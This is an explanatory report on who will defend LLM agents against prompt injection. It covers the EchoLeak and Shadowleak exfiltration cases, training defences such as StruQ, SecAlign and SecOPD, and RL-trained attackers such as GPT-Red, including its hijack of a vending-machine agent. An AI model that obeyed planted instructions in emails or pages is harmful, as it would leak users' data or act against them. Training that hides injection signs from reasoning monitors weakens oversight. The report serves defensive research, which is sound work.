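# Who will supply the defence against prompt injection: model developers' training or independent security tools?

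## What is prompt injection, and who can defend against it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or its operator (the company that runs the application). The text can be anywhere the model will read it, such as a chat box, an email, a web page or a job applicant's CV, so the attacker doesn't need malware or a stolen password.

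When language models only wrote text, prompt injection usually did little more than produce a strange answer. An agent is a language model that can also take actions through tools, such as browsing, sending email or running code, so a sentence that misleads it can cause it to leak a file. Companies now sell agents with access to people's mailboxes and browsers, and they disagree about who will make those agents safe. One candidate is the developer, the company that trains the underlying model (such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) and can train it to resist hostile text. The other is the independent supplier, which makes a security product or open-source program to protect a model that someone else trained.

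### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts which token comes next. The application combines the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results into a single sequence for the model to read. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025, that the model has no separate categories for data and instructions, only the next token.

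In a harmless example, a user asks an email agent to summarise the morning's inbox, and the agent's mail tool returns three messages. A colleague writes that the budget meeting has moved to Thursday and asks for the spreadsheet beforehand, a dentist confirms an appointment, and a stranger sends a newsletter. The last line of the newsletter is a request that any assistant summarising the mailbox finish with a sentence in praise of pineapple on pizza. The model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and the three emails as one sequence to continue. It should produce a short note about the meeting, the appointment and the newsletter, but if the injection works, the note will also praise pineapple on pizza.

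The stranger sent an email and the mail tool fetched it, as it should, without anyone breaking into anything. If the stranger replaces the pizza with something the agent can do with its tools, the same mechanism becomes a security hole.

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because legitimate emails can also contain instructions. The colleague's email contains a request to send the spreadsheet, and a good summary has to mention it. If the user had asked the agent to deal with whatever the colleague needed, the agent should have acted on that request. A rule that stripped every request from incoming mail would make the agent much less useful. The model has to work out from the text whose instructions to follow.

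Developers put tags around each part of the sequence to show its role (operator, user, tool result and so on). They train the model to rank those roles, with the aim that it uses tool results as information but never follows instructions in them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained small classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activity alone. When they then gave the model text that sounded like a user but carried the tool tag, the classifiers still identified it mostly as user text, at 87.6 per cent in one model. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the classifiers found the least role confusion to 70 per cent where they found the most.

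So the tag is one cue among several, and the attacker controls the others. The method needs access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for the leading closed models. Those models may do somewhat better. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) offers a cruder check that doesn't need this access. It formally defines what it would mean for a model to separate instructions from data, and provides a dataset and a proxy measure that anyone can compute from the model's answers.

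### The name, and what it covers

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a text into French, followed instructions in the text instead. Warning the model that the text might contain tricks made no difference. The next day the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites that insert visitors' text into database commands. A visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

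Willison hoped that language models might get an equivalent of the cure for SQL injection. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on the current architecture. Two and a half years later, in *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) still expected no reliable defence any time soon. David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is itself harmful, because it leads web security people to expect a similar cure.

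Goodside's examples were direct injections, in which the attacker types the hostile text into the application. Within days of Willison's post, strangers were injecting prompts for fun into a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which ran on GPT-3 and replied to anyone who mentioned remote work.

Indirect prompt injection puts the attacker's text in material that the model reads while working for someone else, as in the inbox example. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of it in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that until then, people had mostly attacked their own sessions with a model. Once a model fetches web pages or reads mail, an attacker can reach other people's sessions without direct access to them. They classified the ways to deliver the text (a page that a search will find, an email sent to the victim, a snippet that the victim copies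 and pastes) and the possible results, including data theft, fraud, slanted summaries, and messages that spread from one mailbox to the next. They also showed working attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. They argued that for a model connected to outside sources, reading untrusted text comes close to running untrusted code.

People often use "jailbreaking" to mean prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its own safety rules, for instance by giving advice that its developer has forbidden. Willison (2024) objected to treating the two terms as synonyms. By his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted input to a trusted prompt, whereas jailbreaking targets the model's own safety filters. But OWASP's *LLM01:2025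 Prompt Injection*, the top entry in the software security foundation's list of risks for language-model applications, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

Willison's distinction is the more useful one for the question of defence. The user is the adversary in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect injection, so training a model to be more loyal to its user helps only against the injection. The distinction also affects how to read published figures. Clubic reports that the security firm Lakera sent about 3,000 malicious requests to each of 128 models, and that the best model failed on 8.3 per cent of them. This is fair evidence that no model is immune, but it is a poor guide to how often an email will hijack an agent, because the figure combines cases where a model strayed from its instructions, revealed its internal prompts or leaked sensitive data.

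### EchoLeak

In 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security showed that indirect prompt injection worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. A single email to an employee could make Copilot send private information to an outsider. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the message. As SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains, the employee only had to ask Copilot later about a subject the email mentioned, and Copilot would find the email and act on it.

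The attack got past all of Microsoft's defences, which included controls on the links and images through which data might leave and a classifier it had built to catch injections. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished its fix in May, and Aim published in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, and that Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers. The same paper describes a related attack chain, Shadowleak, that worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a Gmail account. OpenAI's product therefore had the same kind of weakness as Microsoft's, and in both cases, as far as anyone knows, outside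 researchers found the weakness first.

### Where a defence acts, and who supplies it

Where a defence acts and who supplies it are separate questions, but arguments about defence tend to treat them as one. Because training the model sounds like a job for developers and putting a filter in front of it sounds like a job for security firms, people argue about training versus filters as if the choice were between OpenAI and the security industry.

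A defence can act in three places. Training can adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that the model itself ignores the hostile text. A detector, which is a separate program or model, can label text or actions as suspicious. Ordinary code in the surrounding software can limit what the agent can do, regardless of the model's output.

OpenAI works in all three. When it launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, published a post describing training that rewards the model for ignoring malicious instructions, new systems to detect and block attacks, and a "logged out mode" in which the agent browses without the user's credentials (Willison reprints much of the post). Outsiders also work in all three. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight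 model (one whose weights the developer publishes for download), to ignore instructions in untrusted data.

| Where the defence acts | Developer as supplier | Independent supplier |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's weights | OpenAI's training of the Atlas agent to ignore malicious instructions | The Berkeley fine-tune of Qwen3.6-27B by Peng and colleagues |
| In a detector | OpenAI's systems that detect and block attacks on Atlas | The detector from the security company ProtectAI |
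| In the surrounding software | Logged-out mode in Atlas | The rule of Willison and Baibhav Bista, which David C recommends: an agent that reads someone's text drops to that person's privileges |

Outsiders cannot work in every cell of the table. They can retrain a model freely only where the developer has released the weights, which leaves out the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Detectors and software limits also work around a closed model, and independent firms have concentrated on these. The five security companies that Clubic interviewed all wanted protection built around the model. They may well be right, but several of them sell such protection. Willison (2022), in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, had already doubted that one language model could guard another. The company that builds the product can also take defences from either column or write its own,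 as Microsoft did with the classifier that EchoLeak evaded.

### What it means for a defence to hold

Nearly every defence stops some attacks, so saying that one "works" means little. A defence holds if attackers who adapt to it rarely succeed, the agent still does its job, and people rely on the defence in real use.

The requirement to withstand adaptive attacks does the most to separate strong defences from weak ones. A static attack comes from a fixed list, written without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack changes in response to how the defence behaves, as a real attacker with time and a motive would. Peng and colleagues tested both kinds on Meta-SecAlign, an earlier training method that they applied to the same Qwen model. Static attacks succeeded on 28.9 per cent of the test cases. They then used PISmith, which trains a second language model to break the defended one,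 and allowed it ten tries per case. It succeeded on 94.0 per cent, compared with 97.9 per cent for the model with no defence. Their own method reduced the PISmith figure to 9.0 per cent.

That's a large improvement, but the adaptive result comes only from cases in which the model answers a request about a piece of text. For agents that use tools, Peng and colleagues tested a fixed attack and report an attack success rate of 4.7 per cent over 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's. Meta-SecAlign did nearly as well, at 5.5 per cent. We don't yet know how their model would fare as an agent under adaptive attack.

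An attack success rate also depends on whether it counts single attempts or scenarios in which at least one of several attempts got through. Suppose a defence lets through 1 attempt in 100. If attempts were independent, someone who sent 100 emails would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, so the same defence could be reported as having an attack success rate of 1 per cent or 63 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may succeed more often than that.

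The first test needs to be paired with a measure of utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with the defence in place. An agent that refused to read email would be safe from attacks sent by email, but it couldn't do any task that required reading email. An oversensitive detector might have blocked the colleague's request for a spreadsheet. Peng and colleagues say that their model's utility stays within a few percentage points of the original model's.

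Deployment is harder to judge. Many companies were using Copilot's classifier when EchoLeak bypassed it, so a defence's presence in a product is weak evidence that it works. It is better evidence when an operator gives an agent access that would be reckless without the defence. By that standard, OpenAI's advice at the launch of Atlas was cautious. Stuckey called prompt injection an unsolved problem and recommended logged-in browsing mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. He gave asking the agent to review the user's email and take whatever action it needed as an example of a riskier request.

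## How are models trained on human-written and simulated attacks?

To train a model against prompt injection, a developer needs many attacks and a correct answer for each. People can write the attacks, or a short program can simulate them by pasting a stray instruction into ordinary data. Most published methods use simulation. Companies that sell agents also collect attacks from people, but they say much less about how they use those attacks.

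### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a model to rank the sources of its text. The operator's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's message, the model's own earlier output, and text returned by tools, such as search results. The model should follow both of two instructions unless they conflict, in which case it should follow the higher-ranked one. A user can therefore ask a car-sales chatbot to answer in Spanish, but can't turn it into a gardening adviser.

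The training examples have to include both compatible and conflicting instructions, because a model that saw only conflicts would learn to ignore everyone below the operator. For compatible instructions, the researchers had a language model write a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into parts. They placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the highest level. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if that left no sensible way to continue.

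For indirect injection, the researchers took existing examples of a model browsing the web and had a second language model, rewarded for confusing the first, write instructions into the search results. The training target was still the right answer to the user's question. For narrow tasks such as summarising, they generated answers with an extra warning not to obey anything in the text and discarded the cases where the injection worked anyway. They then removed the warning before training, so the model learned to act as though it had been warned.

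Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples in two ways. In supervised learning, the model imitates the target answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it is rewarded for answers that score well against people's judgements. They don't give a formula for the reward, but the target answers make clear that they wanted the model to answer as if the injection weren't there.

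The model became 63 per cent more resistant to attempts to extract its system message. It also became up to 34 per cent more resistant to kinds of attack that the researchers had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. However, it refused harmless requests that looked like attacks more often. OpenAI later deployed the method in GPT-4o mini. Wallace and colleagues still expected powerful adversarial attacks to succeed.

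Wallace and colleagues also made a simplifying assumption in their training data by treating every instruction on a web page or in a tool result as hostile. An agent that fully learned this rule would ignore the colleague's request for a spreadsheet even when the user wanted it carried out. They listed this assumption as something to refine.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and makes the training penalty depend on how serious a violation is. It credits Wallace and colleagues with the first defence based on training, although two months earlier a group at Berkeley had released a simpler one.

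### From StruQ to Meta-SecAlign

The Berkeley method has only two ranks, prompt and data. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) compare prompt injection to a weakness of early payphones. Callers could play a control tone down the voice line and get free calls, until the telephone system moved its control signals to a separate channel. StruQ similarly uses ordinary code to put the prompt and the data into separate fields, mark the boundary with reserved delimiters, and strip out anything in the data that imitates them. But the two fields still reach the model as one sequence, so the separation also depends on training.

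The training examples are ordinary tasks, some with an extra instruction pasted into the data field. The target is always the answer to the prompt. If x is the input, including any injection, and y₊ is the correct answer, training minimises −log p(y₊ | x), which makes the correct answer more likely. On a Llama model, this cut the success rate of every hand-written attack tested to below 2 per cent of test cases. It was much less effective against GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply. GCG's success rate fell from 97 to 58 per cent.

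Sizhe Chen, the first author of StruQ, also led the work on its two successors. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that StruQ's training makes the right answer more likely but does little to make the attacker's answer less likely, because a model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write V^L different answers of L tokens. SecAlign therefore trains the model on both answers, teaching it to prefer the right one and reject the attacker's.

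Suppose a model is prompted to give a recipe for the dish named in a data field. The field contains the word "omelette", followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer is a short history of yoga. The yoga question is harmless, but it stands in for any instruction that appears where only data should be.

For each such example, SecAlign minimises a loss known as direct preference optimisation:

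L = −log σ( β · log[ π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x) ] − β · log[ π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x) ] )

Here x is the whole input (the recipe prompt, the omelette and the yoga question), y₊ is the recipe and y₋ is the yoga answer. π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer y given x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability from a frozen copy made before training. Each fraction measures how much training has changed the likelihood of an answer, and the comparison with the frozen copy discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. The number β, which is 0.1 in SecAlign, sets how much a given change counts. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and −log converts that value into a penalty that shrinks towards zero as σ approaches 1.

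Before training starts, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. If training then makes the yoga answer e³⁰ times less likely and doesn't change the recipe's probability, the bracket becomes 0.1 × 30 = 3 and the loss falls to about 0.05. A factor of e³⁰ is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of any particular long answer is tiny to begin with. In tests on Llama-7B, the average log probability of the injected answer was about −140 after StruQ training and about −300 after SecAlign.

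Making the data takes almost no human work, because nobody has to write an attack or judge a response. The program takes the yoga question from another example in the same public dataset and uses that example's answer as the rejected one.

Chen and colleagues tested the result on 208 text tasks. The strongest optimised attack they tried succeeded against StruQ on 27 per cent of the tasks with Mistral-7B-Instruct and 45 per cent with Llama3-8B-Instruct. Against SecAlign, it succeeded on 1 and 8 per cent respectively. That was a large improvement, but the test was narrow because the attacker's goal was always to make the answer begin with one particular word, and a defence has to cope with whatever an attacker might want.

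SecAlign also had a serious flaw, which Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (*Meta-SecAlign*, 2025) found when they applied the method to the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They measured utility on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for agents with tools, and on WASP, which tests web navigation. The attack success rates below are shares of test cases.

| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
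|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| WASP tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| AgentDojo, static attack succeeds | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Text tasks, GCG attack succeeds | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's 0 per cent in the third row means little with utility of only 6.2 per cent in the first. Utility collapsed because SecAlign's training always placed the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In many AgentDojo tasks the last instruction was the user's request, so the model returned an empty answer.

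Meta-SecAlign puts the injection at the start of the data in 45 per cent of examples and at the end in another 45 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent fake the completion of the task before adding the new instruction. With everything else held fixed, varying the position raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 15.5 to 84.5 per cent. The other change is to use the model's own answers from before this training as the preferred and rejected examples, so that it doesn't also have to learn another model's style. When Chen and colleagues used answers from GPT-5 instead, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed dropped to 57.7 per cent and attacks succeeded more often.

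The defended Llama, oddly, completes more AgentDojo tasks than the undefended one. The original often failed to call a tool or got stuck in a loop, and the training fixed this. Chen and colleagues couldn't fully explain the improvement, and it didn't happen with Qwen3.6-27B, where utility fell from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent. A more encouraging result came from a side experiment in which the models were asked to rephrase sentences that were themselves commands. The defended Llama did so correctly 78.9 per cent of the time, against 19.8 per cent for the original, so it had learned to work with instructions as text, which an email agent constantly has to do.

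Chen and colleagues say that the problem isn't solved because, even after Meta-SecAlign, an attacker with access to the weights could still succeed in nearly half of the test cases (bottom row of the table). The method also assumes that the application has correctly labelled which text to trust, so it can't help an agent that has to work this out from context.

### Attacks written by people

Before companies were selling agents, the main public source of human-written attacks was games. In Tensor Trust, players write instructions that stop a model from saying "Access Granted", and other players try to make it say it. Gandalf, from Lakera, hides a password that players try to extract. HackAPrompt was a global competition in tricking models. Wallace and colleagues trained their models on simulated attacks, then tested them on attacks from Tensor Trust and Gandalf. The StruQ team also trained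 on simulated attacks, and tested on attacks from HackAPrompt.

Players of these games type straight into the model, so their attacks are direct injections. They show a lot about how to talk a model out of its instructions, but less about how to hide an instruction in a document such as an invoice. The largest public source on hidden instructions is a competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, in 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and control of a computer. An attack counted as a success only if it did its damage and left no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. About 3 per cent of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5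 Pro.

Developers also pay outside specialists for red-teaming, attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Anthropic trains Claude on a growing library of attacks drawn from automated attackers, outside red teams and monitoring of live use. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025), the company describes placing injections in simulated web pages during training and rewarding Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. An attack devised by one tester can then be used to train every later model. University researchers have no live traffic to learn from, although a security firm with enough customers might have some.

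People are good at finding attacks that nobody has thought to simulate. They notice that a request would look natural in a calendar invitation, or that an agent is more likely to follow instructions in one kind of file than another, and they pursue goals a real criminal would have. A program that inserts unrelated questions into text, such as a question about yoga into a recipe, won't find these attacks.

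But people write attacks slowly, and there aren't many people to do it. The competition needed hundreds of participants to produce fewer than 9,000 successful attacks, whereas Peng and colleagues trained their Berkeley models on 19,000 examples assembled automatically from a public dataset. Human attackers also tend to reuse what has worked for others, so a large collection may contain fewer distinct ideas than its size suggests. And because a model keeps changing while it trains, an attack that a person wrote against last month's version may be little help in finding the current version's weaknesses. No company can rerun a public contest after every update.

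### Where simulated attacks fall short

Simulated attacks are easy to produce in large numbers, but a model can learn to resist them without learning to resist much else. The injected instruction usually comes from a template, so the model never sees anything like an optimised attack in training. The answer the attacker wants is also usually unrelated to the user's request, such as text about yoga when the user asked about an omelette, so the model can learn to resist the attack just by roughly detecting what is off topic.

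Gong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *LOCALALIGN*, focus on the answer an attacker wants. One of their examples asks whether a forecast points to a sunny or cloudy day, and the correct answer is "True". Earlier training data might pair this question with an injected sum whose answer is 98. A real attacker is more likely to want a wrong answer that fits the question, such as the second-best product in a list of recommendations. LocalAlign therefore has a model write an injected instruction that uses the same type of task and the same data but has a different answer. In the forecast example, the instruction asks whether rain is likely, and the answer is "False".

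LocalAlign uses SecAlign's training loss with one change. It raises β when the model gives the right and wrong answers similar probabilities, so that the hardest examples count for more. Gong and colleagues also considered generating GCG attacks during training, which would be closer to true adversarial training. They estimated that this would take 31,928 GPU-hours, compared with about 5 for ordinary fine-tuning.

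The tests of LocalAlign used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. On questions about scientific papers, hand-written attacks against the Llama model succeeded on 45 per cent of test cases after Meta-SecAlign training and on 7 per cent after LocalAlign. When the attacks also imitated the delimiters around the data, the figures were 56 and 9 per cent. PISmith, the attacker that trains itself against a particular defence, was harder to stop. Averaged over two question-answering datasets, its success rate was 97.0 per cent with no defence, 65.0 per cent with Meta-SecAlign and 25.5 per cent with LocalAlign.

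The harder examples seem to be responsible for much of the gain. When Gong and colleagues removed them and kept the rest of the method, the attack success rate on a set of tool-using tasks rose from 0 to 21.5 per cent. LocalAlign also reduced the model's score on a test of following instructions, from 80.3 per cent for the original Llama model to 73.9 per cent. Gong and colleagues report a loss of utility of under two percentage points, but they measure it against Meta-SecAlign. LocalAlign does little about misinformation. When attackers planted false facts without any instruction, they succeeded in 52.6 per cent of cases, compared with 60.0 per cent for the undefended model.

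SecOPD, the method from Peng and colleagues, keeps the simple simulated attacks but changes the feedback. It targets answers that are partly right and partly wrong. For example, a user might ask for an explanation of biodiversity when the text contains an instruction to add a sentence about winter. A model may explain biodiversity well and then add the sentence. SecAlign has no good way to use such a mixed answer.

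SecOPD lets the model in training write its answer to the attacked input. A frozen copy of the original model then goes through the same answer token by token, but with the clean input, from which the injection has been removed. For each token, the feedback is

A = log π₀(token | clean input) − log π(token | attacked input),

where both probabilities also take into account the tokens already written. The explanation of biodiversity is about as likely with or without the injection, so it gets a score near zero and the training mostly leaves it alone. The sentence about winter makes little sense to a model that never saw the instruction, so its tokens get strongly negative scores. The frozen copy needs no special resistance to injections, since it never sees one.

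To check that the finer feedback mattered, Peng and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model with a single score for each answer, as Guo and colleagues had done for the instruction hierarchy in *IH-Challenge* (2026). Another language model judged whether the answer had followed the injection. After this training, PISmith still succeeded on 61.2 per cent of test cases, compared with 9.0 per cent after SecOPD. But on AgentDojo, a static attack succeeded in only 0.7 per cent of cases against the model trained with single scores, compared with 4.7 per cent after SecOPD. That model completed fewer legitimate tasks, however: 82.5 per cent, compared with 90.7 per cent after SecOPD.

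Because SecOPD trains the model to reason as though the injection weren't there, the model's written reasoning doesn't mention noticing one. Peng and colleagues point out that this could weaken detectors that check the reasoning for signs of an attack. A developer who uses SecOPD might therefore make the detector supplier's job harder.

Training also takes more compute when models reason at length before answering, because a method that supervises the output has to cover thousands of tokens per example. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, avoid this by training on the model's internal activations. They run a clean input through a frozen copy of the model and a version containing an injection through the model being trained. Both inputs end with the same few tokens, typically about six, which mark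 the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. The loss is the squared distance between the two models' activations at each of those tokens, in every layer. Training shrinks that distance, so the model begins its reply in nearly the state it would have been in without the injection.

Shah and colleagues used only 500 simulated injections and 500 harmless prompts, and compared activation training with training on the outputs of the same five reasoning models. Each test was a single exchange about a piece of text, with no tools. On OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, static attacks from one benchmark succeeded in 29.6 per cent of cases after activation training and 4.4 per cent after output training. An attacker trained against each defended model succeeded in 37.0 per cent of cases after activation training and 57.4 per cent after output training, so the static result alone would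 have favoured the method that was easier for such an attacker to break.

Activation training wasn't better on every model. On Phi-4-reasoning, training on the outputs resisted the adaptive attacker better, but made the model noticeably worse at its ordinary tasks. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, both methods stopped nearly all the static attacks, but neither withstood the adaptive attacker. Shah and colleagues think that better settings, or accepting a greater loss of utility, might have helped there.

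## What changes when another model writes the attacks?

The simulated attacks in SecAlign's training data stay the same however well the model learns to resist them. Adversarial training in the strict sense uses attacks aimed at the model as it currently stands. Researchers write it as a min-max problem:

min_θ E[ max_{a ∈ A} L(θ, x ⊕ a, y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, x for an ordinary input (such as the request to summarise the inbox, with the three emails) and y for the right response. A is the set of texts an attacker could plant, and x ⊕ a is x with the text a planted in it. The loss L is large when the model's response is far from y. The inner maximum finds the planted text that causes the largest loss with the model's present weights. The outer minimum then adjusts the weights to make even that loss small, on average (E) over the training inputs. Each adjustment can change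 which attack is worst, so the search has to start again after every step.

Adversarial training began with image classifiers, where finding each attack takes fairly little computation. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, and the model's gradient shows which way to change it. Attacks are harder to find in text because tokens have no in-between values. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10¹⁰⁰ different strings, and a string one token away from a working attack may do nothing. Attacks on agents are harder still to find, because ordinary programs run the agents' tool calls and no gradient passes through those programs.

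Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, put the fastest gradient-based searches at about one GPU-minute per training example. They also tried adjusting the numbers that represent tokens inside the model, which was quicker but didn't work well. In practice, people who train models against attacks use a second language model to look for an attack that is bad enough, rather than the worst possible one.

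### Training the attacker

In May 2025 Google described fine-tuning Gemini on attacks that automated attackers had generated. Self-RedTeam, published the following month, trained an attacker and a defender together, though for jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) announced an attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that the company was using to find and patch weaknesses in its Atlas browser agent before criminals exploited them. Fortune (2025) quoted Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, as saying that the company was "investing heavily" in this approach.

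Reinforcement learning suits the job because it needs no gradient from the target, only a verdict on whether each attack worked. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, set out the usual procedure. The attacker writes a group of injections for the same task, and each one earns a reward r of 1 if the target obeys it and 0 if not. Each injection then gets the score

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two injections out of eight work, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so the two successes score +1.73 and the six failures −0.58. Training makes the attacker likelier to write text like the successes.

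But if all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing. This tends to happen at first against a well-defended model. According to *PISmith* (2026), an attacker trained in the standard way made almost no progress against an 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model. PISmith avoids this problem by encouraging more varied wording while successes are rare and by changing how much weight each score carries. Another attacker, RL-Hammer, trains against an undefended model and a defended one together, so that some of its early attempts succeed.

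### How OpenAI built GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is an attacker of this kind on a much larger scale. OpenAI trained it on tasks it already used to make its models more capable, modified to give an attacker an opening (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026, *GPT-Red*). In a browsing task, GPT-Red can rewrite the text of one website before the defender reads it. In other tasks it can edit an email body, a calendar entry, a file in a code project or the output of some other tool. It also has an image generator for attacks on agents that read screenshots or scanned documents. Because OpenAI keeps adding capability tasks, the attacker gets more environments to train in as the models become more capable.

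Each task has a threat model that defines what the attacker can see and change. GPT-Red can alter a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, but not the user's own configuration files. It usually has access to the user's latest message and the text it will replace, but never to the defender's weights.

A round of training starts with a goal for GPT-Red, such as getting the defender to send out simulated private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on what the defender did. Once the attack seems good enough or time runs out, GPT-Red submits a final version. Programs and judge models check that version against the threat model, and an attack that breaks the rules gets no reward. If the attack is valid, the defender encounters it partway through the task and continues from there. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

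GPT-Red earns a reward when a valid attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one when it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task. A defender that stopped work at the first odd sentence would deny GPT-Red its reward without earning one itself, so this training doesn't encourage it to refuse tasks such as reading email.

Wallace and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to check whether the attacker also needs to learn. They trained a small GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model instructed to attack, the same kind of attacker with the ability to test its drafts, and one that learned alongside the defender. With the learning attacker, the defender improved fastest and ended up most resistant to direct injections it hadn't seen. This is the paper's clearest evidence for self-play, in which the two sides train against each other, but it covers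 only direct injection.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against a varied population of models, many already resistant to different attacks, so that no single attack would work on all of them. In one run with nine frozen defenders, Wallace and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten each model and tried them on the other eight. The attacks often failed, which suggests the attacker had learned to probe each model for its own weaknesses.

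GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained against defenders up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

OpenAI then had GPT-Red generate attacks for the training of GPT-5.6, mixed in with that model's ordinary tasks. GPT-Red had already finished training, so GPT-5.6 trained against a strong attacker that no longer changed, and the full min-max game took place only between GPT-Red and the models it had trained against. For one large set of attacks, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back one dataset from each kind of task and all agentic coding. OpenAI had used earlier attackers in the same way since GPT-5.2, according to the paper,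 or since GPT-5.3, according to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's post announcing the work.

### GPT-Red as an attacker

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. Against GPT-5.1, it found a working attack in 84 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the human attackers. GPT-Red's lead comes partly from testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it had the same testing tool as GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

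Another test targeted an AI agent that runs a vending-machine business in OpenAI's office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, a company that tests agents on practical work, takes orders from staff over the messaging service Slack, sets prices and restocks. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and practised on a simulation before attacking the real one. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. The message that worked was written to look as if it came from a trusted administrator. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still being tested in July.

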